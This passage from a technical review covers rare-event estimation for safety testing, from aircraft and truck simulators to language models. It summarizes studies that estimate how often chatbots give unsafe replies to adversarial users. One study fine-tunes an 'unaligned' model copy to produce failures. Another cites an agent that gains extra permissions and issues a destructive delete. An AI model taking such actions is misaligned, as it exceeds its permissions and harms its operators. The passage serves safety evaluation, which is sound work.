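Each factor of the weight is then V(s)/V(s′). Every V in the product cancels except the first, which is the failure probability p, and the last, which is 1 for a failing run. All failing runs therefore have weight p, and any error in the estimate comes from imperfections in the network. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula for simulators in which the disturbance fully determines the next state.

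The formula also shows how a proposal with a single peak can handle a pendulum that can fall either way. Pushing the pendulum in the direction it already leans makes failure more likely. Because the proposal depends on the state, one network can learn to push left in some states and right in others. The network that Delecki and colleagues trained adds torque in whichever direction the pendulum already leans.

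Nobody knows V in practice, and small errors still compound. If the network's means are off by 0.1 standard deviations on each of the F-16's 1,200 inputs, the average squared weight grows about 160,000-fold.

### The Markov chain inside the alternative

The network needs failing runs to learn from, and the tester has none at first. Delecki and colleagues start with a network that imitates the disturbance distribution, keep a set of trajectories, and repeat three steps:

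1. Simulate one new run for each trajectory in the set, with disturbances from the current network.
2. Replace each old trajectory by its new one with probability min(1, w̃(new)/w̃(old)), where w̃ is the importance weight times the smoothed failure weight.
3. Adjust the network so that it would produce the resulting set more often.

Step 2 is the independent Metropolis-Hastings move described earlier, so the method still relies on MCMC for its training data. The final estimate uses every simulated run, including the rejected ones, and weights each using the version of the network that produced it. If the chains mix badly, the network learns a worse proposal, which makes the estimate noisier but in theory leaves it unbiased.

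In the first rounds the network's distribution still resembles p(x), so acceptance depends almost entirely on robustness. With the paper's smoothing, a safe run that comes 0.05 units closer to failure has about 150 times the weight. Each chain therefore keeps the most dangerous run it has found so far. As in splitting, a misleading robustness score can steer training towards the wrong failures.

The printed pseudocode doesn't quite follow the Metropolis-Hastings rule, because it compares the new run's weight under the current network with the old run's weight under an earlier version. Recomputing the old weight under the current network would take no simulation.

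### Results on four systems

Delecki and colleagues ran ten trials on each system, with 50,000 simulations per trial. The table gives the mean absolute error as a fraction of the true failure probability. The policy-gradient method, developed earlier by Corso, Kim and colleagues, trains a similar network by reinforcement learning.

| System | Random inputs | Direct Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy method | Policy gradient | State-dependent sampler |
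|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Car and pedestrian | 500 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| F-16 ground collision | 1,200 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

The new sampler has the smallest error on all four systems, and its worst result is on one of the smaller systems. On the F-16, its estimates varied by about 10%. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 1.5 million runs to match that, 30 times as many as the sampler used. The pendulum error may be smaller than it looks, because the reference value comes from 10 million direct runs with about 196 failures and so has an error of 7% itself.

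Ten trials could easily miss an occasional bad estimate. If a run from the untrained network fails, its weight is close to 1 and it adds 1/50,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, to the estimate, which would double the result on the pendulum. With 1,000 such early runs per trial, this would happen in about 2% of trials.

The number of inputs per step is another limit, separate from the total, because the network's task depends on it. Corso, Kim and colleagues report that their methods failed in early tests with many inputs per step. Delecki and colleagues tried at most six, on the F-16, while the car with laser sensors described earlier had 240. The sampler must also be able to read the simulator's state and choose disturbances during the run. In the OpenPilot study, the simulator drew all 426 inputs at the start, so the whole problem would be a single step.

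The table has no MCMC sampler, but the formulas from earlier sections suggest that subset simulation might have done well. If it kept a tenth of the runs at each level, used every state the chains visited, and correlation quadrupled the variance at the later levels, its error on the F-16 with 50,000 runs would be about 10%, the same as the learned sampler's. These formulas tend to understate the error, and the chains might mix worse than assumed here, which only an experiment could show.

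### Generating whole trajectories by removing noise

A *diffusion model* is a neural network that generates data by turning random noise into a realistic example in many small steps. To train it, one takes real examples and repeatedly applies

x → √(1 − β_k) x + √β_k z,

where z is standard normal noise. This is the autoregressive move from earlier without the failure test. After enough steps only noise remains, and the network learns to undo the steps one by one.

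In *diffusion-based failure sampling*, Delecki and colleagues train such a model on disturbance trajectories labelled with their robustness, so that the tester can request runs at a chosen distance from failure. For the F-16, the training loop is:

1. Draw 10,000 trajectories from p(x), simulate them and train the model.
2. Request 10,000 new trajectories, with target robustness values spread evenly between failure and the current threshold.
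3. Simulate them and lower the threshold to the value that the most dangerous 30% pass.
4. Retrain on all the runs so far that pass the previous threshold, and return to step 2 until the threshold reaches failure.

The whole process has a budget of 100,000 simulations. It resembles multilevel splitting, except that a network instead of a Markov chain produces the next generation of runs. On the two-corner problem, labelling the runs with their robustness cut the number of rounds from eight to four.

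The researchers compared 1,000 generated trajectories with 1,000 real failures from direct Monte Carlo. They drew a neighbourhood around each real failure, extending to the fifth-nearest other real failure. *Coverage* is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one generated trajectory. *Density* is the average number of neighbourhoods that a generated trajectory falls into, scaled so that a perfect sampler scores about 1. The *failure rate* is the share of generated trajectories that fail.

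One baseline is the cross-entropy method with two normal distributions. The other is *adaptive stress testing*, in which a reinforcement-learning agent searches for the most likely failure. On the F-16, the results over five repetitions were:

| Method | Density | Coverage | Failure rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.886 | 0.981 | 0.687 | 7.6 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.742 | 0.341 | 0.424 | 0.7 |
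| Adaptive stress testing | 0.156 | 0.002 | 0.410 | 12.9 |

Even a perfect sampler would average a coverage of about 0.97. A neighbourhood is empty when the five points nearest its centre are all real failures, which has probability 1/2⁵ if real and generated failures follow the same distribution. The diffusion model therefore scores about as well on coverage as a perfect sampler would. But coverage is insensitive to uncommon failures, because missing a failure mode that contains 1% of the failures would lower it by only about 0.01.

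The lunar lander results show that the failure rate alone is a poor measure of performance. The stress-testing agent's runs failed 91% of the time, compared with 67% for the diffusion model's. But the agent kept producing nearly the same crash, so its coverage was 0.03, compared with 0.88 for the diffusion model. The cross-entropy method found no failures.

The algorithm doesn't guarantee that the runs it generates appear in the right proportions. The disturbance distribution enters only through the first 10,000 runs, and no weight or acceptance test corrects later drift. The evidence that the proportions are about right is the comparison with 1,000 real failures, which a tester wouldn't have if the failure were truly rare.

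The method also produces samples but does not estimate the failure probability. The only probabilities in the paper come from direct Monte Carlo, and the one for the two-corner problem is about ten times too high.

Training time matters when the simulator is fast. Direct Monte Carlo needed 4.7 core-days to find the F-16 failures, so 15 cores could match the diffusion method's 7.6 hours and also give the tester exact samples and a failure probability. For the lander, direct Monte Carlo would need about 1,700 cores to match the diffusion method's time. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the same diffusion approach to the observation errors that make a car collide at a four-way intersection.

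The diffusion paper doesn't run an MCMC sampler either. It cites the group's 2023 paper for the statement that black-box MCMC struggles in high dimensions, but that paper tested only one gradient-free MCMC method, Particle Gibbs. So neither of the two papers on learned proposals measures the limits it attributes to MCMC.

### A commercial truck

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried diffusion-based sampling and adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving truck system. They worked with Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer that helped fund the study. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance.

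The truck's commercial planning software was a black box to the researchers. It never collided in direct Monte Carlo runs, while a simpler driver model collided in 40% of them.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Test runs with a collision | Average log density of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 0 | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
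| Diffusion model | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Each run took about 47 seconds, so direct Monte Carlo took 26 hours. The diffusion model took 13 hours to train and 4 to test. (The paper's text mentions 500 test runs for this model, but the table and the detailed results give 300.) The test runs contained nine collisions. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

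The stress-testing agent often caused collisions, but its noise was typically about 600 orders of magnitude less probable than the noise in the diffusion model's collisions. Unless the agent's runs were much longer, the assumed sensor would practically never produce such errors. The noise in the diffusion model's collisions was about as likely as the noise in ordinary runs, so those collisions are better candidates for failures that could really happen.

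Warner and colleagues then grouped 300 of the agent's collisions by their noise patterns and found three groups. Replaying a typical pattern from each group caused a collision in every scenario they tried. Three patterns are easier for an engineer to work with than 300 separate crashes.

Despite the study's title, the researchers didn't compute importance weights or a failure probability. Zero collisions in 2,000 runs are compatible with a collision rate as high as about 1 in 700, so the failures may not be very rare. The researchers chose the noise distribution themselves instead of measuring a sensor's noise, tested only one type of manoeuvre, and didn't check any collision outside the simulator. The study shows that a learned proposal can find failures in commercial software within a day of computing, but the researchers didn't include MCMC in their comparison.

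### Flows compared with a Markov chain

A normalising flow, the type of network that Sinha and colleagues use for warping, generates samples and gives their exact probability density. This makes it convenient for importance sampling, because the tester can compute every weight. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) starts from an already trained flow and searches for a good proposal distribution over the simple random numbers that the flow takes as input.

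*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) sends several normal distributions through one shared flow. Training pushes these components apart so that they settle on different failure modes, and mixes in samples from a much broader distribution to find new modes. The method needs no simulator gradients. Unlike the studies above, this one includes an MCMC baseline, the original version of subset simulation, which tests each input separately.

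The first comparison uses an artificial problem with 100, 200 or 300 inputs and a failure probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. Subset simulation's estimates varied by 23%, 25% and 25%, and their averages were within about 5% of the true value. Tripling the number of inputs had almost no effect, but the effective dimension is four in all three cases because robustness depends on only four weighted sums of the inputs.

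The learned proposal was more accurate, with variation of 6%, 10% and 13%. It used about 72,000 simulations, whereas subset simulation with 50,000 samples per level would use about 320,000 if it kept a tenth of them at each level. Independent samples would have given subset simulation an error of about 3%, so its chains mixed very slowly. The cause must be the narrow, curved shape of the failure region, because the error was just as large with 100 inputs as with 300.

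In a second problem, Neal's funnel, one input controls how widely all the others vary. Helal and Elvira also tested an earlier flow-based method called REIN. The table gives estimates averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Random inputs | True probability | New flow method | REIN | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.92 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 51 | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.03 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
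| 101 | 6.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.74 × 10⁻⁶ | no result | 6.98 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 51 inputs, REIN's estimates were 4.5 times too low but varied by only 3%. A tester who repeated the calculation would have seen close agreement and trusted the answer. Subset simulation varied by 12% and was right on average. (The logarithmic errors printed for REIN are too large to match these averages, so some of its figures must be wrong.)

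The new method can also miss failures if the tester chooses too few components. On a test problem with four separate failure regions, using two components gave a relative error of 0.51 with 50 simulations per training round and 0.38 with 1,000. Using four components reduced these errors to 0.03 and 0.01. Helal and Elvira write that the method needs no prior knowledge of the number of failure modes, but in this test, matching the number of components to the number of failure regions reduced the error far more than running twenty times as many simulations.

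### Capping the weights

A common way to prevent very large weights is to use a *defensive mixture*, which draws a share α of the runs from the learned distribution and the rest from p(x). The mixture's density is at least (1 − α)p(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5.

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use this cap to prove an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. They sample a system's starting state instead of its disturbances. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the learned failure region missed some failures, but the limit still held because 85% of the runs came from the original distribution. With a million runs, the limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from direct Monte Carlo and a true value of about 1.37%.

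Such a guarantee requires many runs when failures are rare. One term of the limit is 7 ln(2/δ) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)], where N is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 50,000 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this term alone is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, so the limit can't be as low as 10⁻⁵ however good the proposal is. Direct Monte Carlo with no failures in 50,000 runs would give a limit of 6 × 10⁻⁵.

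The cap also does little to reveal a missing failure mode. If the learned half of the mixture covers only the right corner in the two-corner example, 1,800 runs have about a 0.2% chance of finding a failure on the left. The estimate will almost always be half the true value, but if a run does fail on the left, the estimate will be about 300 times too high. Corso, Kim and colleagues found no benefit from defensive sampling on the pendulum, and they suggest that one reason is that the runs from p(x) never failed. Other researchers are trying to make simpler proposals more dependable, as in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026).

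### Adding an acceptance test

A trained network can generate new failures much faster than a chain. On the two-corner problem, about 90% of the runs generated by the trained diffusion model were failures, and the tester could simulate all the runs in parallel. The autoregressive chain described earlier yields only about 100 effective samples of an irrelevant input from 10,000 simulations that must run one after another. But the diffusion model's coverage was 0.84 instead of the ideal 0.97, so its failures didn't quite match the true distribution.

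The tester can correct such errors by using the trained network as the proposal in a Metropolis-Hastings chain. The acceptance test compares the importance weights of the candidate and the current run. This restores the right proportions however inaccurate the network is, provided that the network can generate every failure. The network must stay fixed while the chain runs, and the tester must be able to compute its density q(x), which is easy for a flow or the state-dependent sampler but takes extra work for a diffusion model.

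The chain can alternate between small autoregressive moves and independent draws from the network, because both preserve the failure distribution. Suppose the learned proposal for the two-corner example is an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on (3, 3) and (−3, 3). About 6% of its candidates pass the acceptance test, and half of those lie in the other corner, so the chain changes corners about once in 33 draws. The small moves explore the current corner between draws, but alone they would practically never cross the gap.

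If the network proposes failures in the right corner nine times as often as in the left, the chain still spends half its time in the left corner. Few candidates land there, but once the chain accepts one, it rejects most candidates from the right corner. If the network never generates failures in the left corner, the acceptance test can't add them.

In the OpenPilot study, Norden and colleagues reduced this risk by using splitting to find failures before they trained their generative model. The tester could also hold out some direct Monte Carlo or fresh splitting runs from training and check whether the network assigns a reasonable density to their failures. A failure with a very large importance weight would reveal a region the network had missed.

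## Language models as the system under test

The disturbances so far have been numbers, such as torques, gusts and sensor errors. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the disturbance trajectory x is a sequence of tokens. A failure is a rare harmful or wrong output.

### Which parts carry over

Randomness can enter through the prompts, which vary between users, and through the replies, because the model picks each token at random and can give many replies to the same prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the product of the probabilities of the tokens it picks is exactly p(x) for the reply, so the tester doesn't have to guess the disturbance distribution for replies. Someone still has to decide how likely each prompt is.

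Metropolis-Hastings needs only ratios of probabilities, so it works for tokens as well as numbers. The forward half of the shooting move also works for language models. The sampler keeps the first 30 tokens of a failing reply, has the model regenerate the rest, and accepts the new reply if it also fails.

The autoregressive move is less useful for language models. A tester can generate each token from a random number, but a small change in that number either leaves the token unchanged or replaces it with a different one, and replacing an early token can change the whole rest of the reply.

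There is a similar problem with gradients. The network is differentiable, but tokens are discrete, so a sampler can use the gradient only to estimate which token swaps are likely to help.

The larger problem is finding a robustness score. An agent either deletes the wrong database or doesn't, and no obvious measure, like the distance in metres between two cars, shows how close a harmless run came to failure. Without one, splitting can't rank the safe runs.

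### Swapping tokens in a prompt

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) worked around the lack of a score for closeness to failure by choosing a very simple kind of failure. Their model reads a random prompt x and outputs the token with the highest *logit*, the number the model assigns to each possible token. A run fails if that token is a particular target t, so the target's logit, M_t(x), measures closeness to failure. The targets weren't harmful, but their true probabilities could be measured.

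The chain samples prompts from a tilted density proportional to p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T), where a smaller temperature T pushes harder towards failure. One move has four steps:

1. Pick a random position i in the prompt, which currently holds token u.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit at that position. This gives a number g_v for every token v in the vocabulary, which estimates how v would affect the logit.
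3. Draw a replacement v with probability proportional to p_i(v) exp(g_v/T), where p_i(v) is how common v is at that position.
4. Run the model on the new prompt x′ and accept it with probability min(1, A), where

A = [p_i(v)/p_i(u)] × exp((M_t(x′) − M_t(x))/T) × φ(x′ → x)/φ(x → x′)

and φ is the probability of proposing each move.

If the gradient is the same at both prompts, nearly everything in A cancels and leaves exp((actual change − predicted change)/T). For example, if T = 1 and a swap raises the logit by 2 when the gradient predicted 3, the chain accepts the swap 37% of the time. As with the approximate gradients in the previous sections, a bad prediction slows the chain down but doesn't change its target.

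To recover the failure probability, Wu and Hilton give each failing sample its importance weight, Z exp(−M_t/T), and estimate the normalising constant Z from the same samples. Substituting one into the other gives

probability ≈ [sum of exp(−M_t/T) over failing samples] / [sum of exp(−M_t/T) over all samples].

The last line of Wu and Hilton's pseudocode inverts the weight, but the formula in the text is correct. Ordinary prompts have low logits, so they contribute large terms to the sum in the denominator, but the tilted chain seldom visits them. If it misses them, the estimate is too high. Intermediate densities, as in bridge sampling, would reduce this risk. Wu and Hilton report that in practice most of the error came from other steps.

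### Four billion prompts for the reference

The test models were small transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The prompts had 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words, Spanish text or fragments of Python code. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts and picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A target token with probability 10⁻⁹ comes up only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts, so its reference value has an error near 50%.

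Each method then had about 65,000 model calls per target, although the Markov chain used half as many again for burn-in. It had three main competitors:

- *Independent tokens* is importance sampling with a separate proposal for each position, learned from average gradients.
- *Recombined activations* never looks for a failure. It splits the network's last internal vector into two parts and pairs up parts from different prompts as if they were independent, which turns 65,000 prompts into about 4 billion artificial vectors.
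- *Gaussian fit* extrapolates from the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

The table gives a typical factor by which an estimate was wrong, calculated from the mean squared error of the logarithm averaged over the eight distributions.

| Model | Best constant guess | Gaussian fit | Recombined activations | Independent tokens | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 11 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
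| 2 layers | 14 | 12 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 12 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

The Markov chain is the only method whose error falls as the model grows. Wu and Hilton think that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which a proposal with independent tokens can't represent. But an error factor of 5 is still large, and on the four-layer model it ranged from under 3 for one kind of prompt to over 10 for another. The scores also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets, which a tester wouldn't have.

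One argument for estimating probabilities without searching for failures applies to MCMC in general. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, and one particular hash counts as a failure. Finding a prompt with that hash is practically impossible, so the chain would never reach a failure and the estimate would be zero. But we can work out the probability by treating the hash as random. Recombining activations is a first attempt at this kind of reasoning, though its accuracy levelled off below that of both sampling methods as the number of samples grew.

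### Learning the distance to failure

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the levels of subset simulation but supplies the missing score by computing it from labelled examples of failures and normal runs instead of writing it by hand. An encoder network turns each run into a vector, and a simple formula, called a *ruler*, scores how close that vector is to the known failures. One ruler, for example, measures how far the vector lies along the line from the average normal run to the average failure.

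This works only if failures cluster in the encoder's space, apart from normal runs, and if a higher score means failure is more likely. A new kind of failure that looks nothing like the labelled ones could score as safe.

The first test used a classifier of handwritten digits, with random perturbations added to each image. Over 100 images, the average failure probability was 0.403%. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while conventional subset simulation gave 0.964%. Wang and colleagues report an average error 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional method's. However, the conventional method was a weak baseline because it indicated failures for 70 images where the reference had none, which they attribute to a badly set threshold. At a failure probability of 0.4%, direct Monte Carlo needs about 25,000 runs for a 10% error, whereas the new method used more than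 660,000 per image.

The second test estimated how often the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives unsafe replies when a fraction η of its users are adversarial. A run counted as a failure if a separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave the reply a probability above 0.80 of being unsafe. The encoder used the classifier's internal representation of the reply, compressed from 4,096 numbers to 64. The best ruler was the reply's position along the direction in which these representations vary most.

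Its top scores don't coincide exactly with failures, so the algorithm estimates the probability of scoring above a cutoff and then corrects it:

P(failure) = P(above cutoff) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of runs scoring above the cutoff that fail, and recall is the share of all failures that score above it. If 0.01% of runs score above the cutoff, precision is 80% and recall is 25%, then the failure probability is 0.032%.

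For values of η from 0.1% to 10%, the estimates differed from the reference by 2.6% on average. The reference was itself uncertain by about 28%, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy to within a few percent. The choice of ruler mattered far more, since the one that had done best on the digits was wrong here by a factor of about 40.

When few users are adversarial, ordinary users can greatly inflate the estimate even if they rarely cross the cutoff. At η = 0.1%, the estimate doubles if ordinary users cross the cutoff a thousandth as often as adversarial users. The correction also depends on the population. For a different kind of adversarial user, the old precision and recall gave an estimate 42% too low, and refitting them reduced the error to 2.9%.

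The rarity in this experiment is somewhat artificial. Between 5% and 25% of the adversarial conversations failed at a given turn, and Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by η to get a rare-event probability. A tester could estimate a 5% rate with a relative standard error of 10% from about 1,900 adversarial conversations, then multiply by η in the same way. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the learned score can find failures that are rare even among adversarial users. The paper also doesn't describe a Metropolis-Hastings move on tokens, which a sampler would need to turn one conversation into another.

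Wang and colleagues also prove that if the share of samples kept at each level is, on average, no larger than the true probability of passing, then with 95% confidence the estimate is at most 20 times the true value. There is no such limit on underestimation, which happens when the chain misses a failure mode.

### A copy of the model that fails more often

Importance sampling needs a proposal that writes failing replies, and Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use an altered copy of the language model itself. The prompt stays fixed and only the reply is random. Each round of training samples replies from the copy and adjusts its weights to increase

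surrogate − λ × penalty.

The *surrogate* is a differentiable quantity that tends to rise as failure becomes more likely. For the event that a reply contains a given word, it is the word's log probability averaged over positions in the reply. The penalty measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities differ from the original's, and the algorithm raises λ when the importance weights become too uneven. Training differentiates the probabilities along replies the copy has already generated, so it doesn't need the derivative of a discrete choice.

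Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. Most events were the appearance of a single word in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. At each position in an ordinary reply, the model assigns a probability to the word coming next, even if the word never appears. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability from every reply. This let them check probabilities near 10⁻⁹ to within about 1%.

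The next table shows how many replies each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value, for words with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

| Model | Reply length | Altered copy | Direct Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small | 50 | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2 | 10 | 1,445 | 135 million |

Training the copy takes another 38,400 replies. Even including training, the method cut computing time for GPT-2 by a factor of about 1,750 for the short replies and 950 for the long ones. It did less well when a reply had to contain three given words in any order. For the rarest such event, with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, it cut computing time by a factor of 11. For an event with a probability of 0.66%, training made the method take almost 150 times as much computing time as direct Monte Carlo.

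Yang and colleagues also ran an MCMC sampler for replies, which Dorman and colleagues had published earlier in 2026. They gave it 1.38 times the computing budget of one estimate from 128 replies, training included. The sampler was accurate for moderately rare words but found no failures below a probability of about 10⁻⁵. Yang and colleagues suggest that small changes to a reply rarely reach isolated groups of failures. The comparison is direct evidence against one MCMC sampler, but the developers of a competing method ran it, and it didn't include multilevel splitting.

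### Failures that the copy never writes

The altered copy has a coverage problem of its own. Let r be the share of its replies that fail. For N replies, the relative variance of the estimate satisfies

N × relative variance = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r,

where χ² measures the mismatch between the copy's failures and the original model's. It is zero when the copy produces each kind of failure in the right proportion. With r = 0.5 and no mismatch, 100 replies give a 10% error.

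Suppose the original model can fail in two equally common ways, but only one in 10,000 of the copy's failures is of the second kind. Then χ² is about 2,500, and the same accuracy takes about 500,000 replies. A tester who draws 1,000 replies sees about 500 failures, and 95% of the time none is of the second kind. In that case, the weights look even but the estimate is half the true value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights, which control λ during training, don't guarantee that the copy covers failures it hasn't produced.

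The surrogate therefore has to cover every important way of failing, but including harmless runs does less damage. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A surrogate based on whether the agent issues such a command would also favour attempts made without the permissions, which only wastes samples. But if the surrogate covered only one particular command, it could steer the copy away from all the others.

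### School maths with blanks to fill

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used no surrogate. It turned nine school maths problems into templates whose names and numbers could vary, with about 100,000 versions of each. A run failed if the majority of several sampled answers was wrong, so every run could be judged against the correct answer, without a classifier.

Failures were highly concentrated. In one template, about 82% of errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, occurred when one fraction was 2/7. In another, 81% of errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite occurred when one number was 35. The cross-entropy method exploits this by learning which values to choose more often in each blank. Kim and colleagues mix the learned proposal with the original uniform distribution to cap the importance weights.

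The method needed up to 156 times fewer model runs for the same precision. In one template, it could distinguish Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which failed on 0.061% of the versions, from gpt-oss-20b, which failed on 0.025%.

Only sampled failures can update the proposal. If a batch contains none, the proposal doesn't change and the next batch is direct Monte Carlo again. At "five nines", a failure rate of one in 100,000, finding the first failure would take about 100,000 questions on average. Most of the measured failure rates were between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and Kim and colleagues left out model and template combinations with too few failures to study.

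Coverage is a concern here too. The method treats the blanks as independent, so it can't concentrate on a particular combination of values without also favouring other combinations of the same values. If one error pattern dominates the early batches, the proposal also moves away from patterns that haven't been sampled yet, and finding them then depends on samples from the uniform part of the mixture.

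### Who decides what counts as a failure

The four studies replace the expert's distance measure in different ways, and they need different access to the model.

| Study | Guide towards failure | Gradients of the tested model | Access to the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The target token's logit | Yes | Weights |
| Wang and colleagues | A score learned from labelled failures | No | Replies |
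| Yang and colleagues | A surrogate written by the tester | Yes | Weights, to train a copy |
| Kim and colleagues | Failures already found | No | Replies |

An outside tester who can only send prompts to a commercial model could use just the second and fourth rows. The second also requires the safety classifier's internal representations, which are available when the classifier is an open model.

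Only Wu and Hilton's guide comes from the model without extra human input, because their failure is a single token. Yang and colleagues still need someone who knows what tends to accompany a failure. Kim and colleagues need someone to write the templates and the correct answers. Wang and colleagues remove the hand-written formula, but they need failures labelled by the safety classifier and someone to choose a metric.

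That classifier's mistakes bias the estimated failure probability. Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful reply in 100,000, and the classifier catches all of these but also flags one in 10,000 harmless replies. The estimate is then about 11 times too high, however many simulations the tester runs. A sampler that favors high classifier scores will also favor these false alarms, so most of the replies it returns as failures will be harmless.

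People can correct for false alarms by reading a random sample of the flagged replies, chosen in proportion to their weights, and multiplying the estimate by the share that are actually harmful. Missed failures are much harder to correct for because they are scattered among the vast number of replies the classifier passed as safe.
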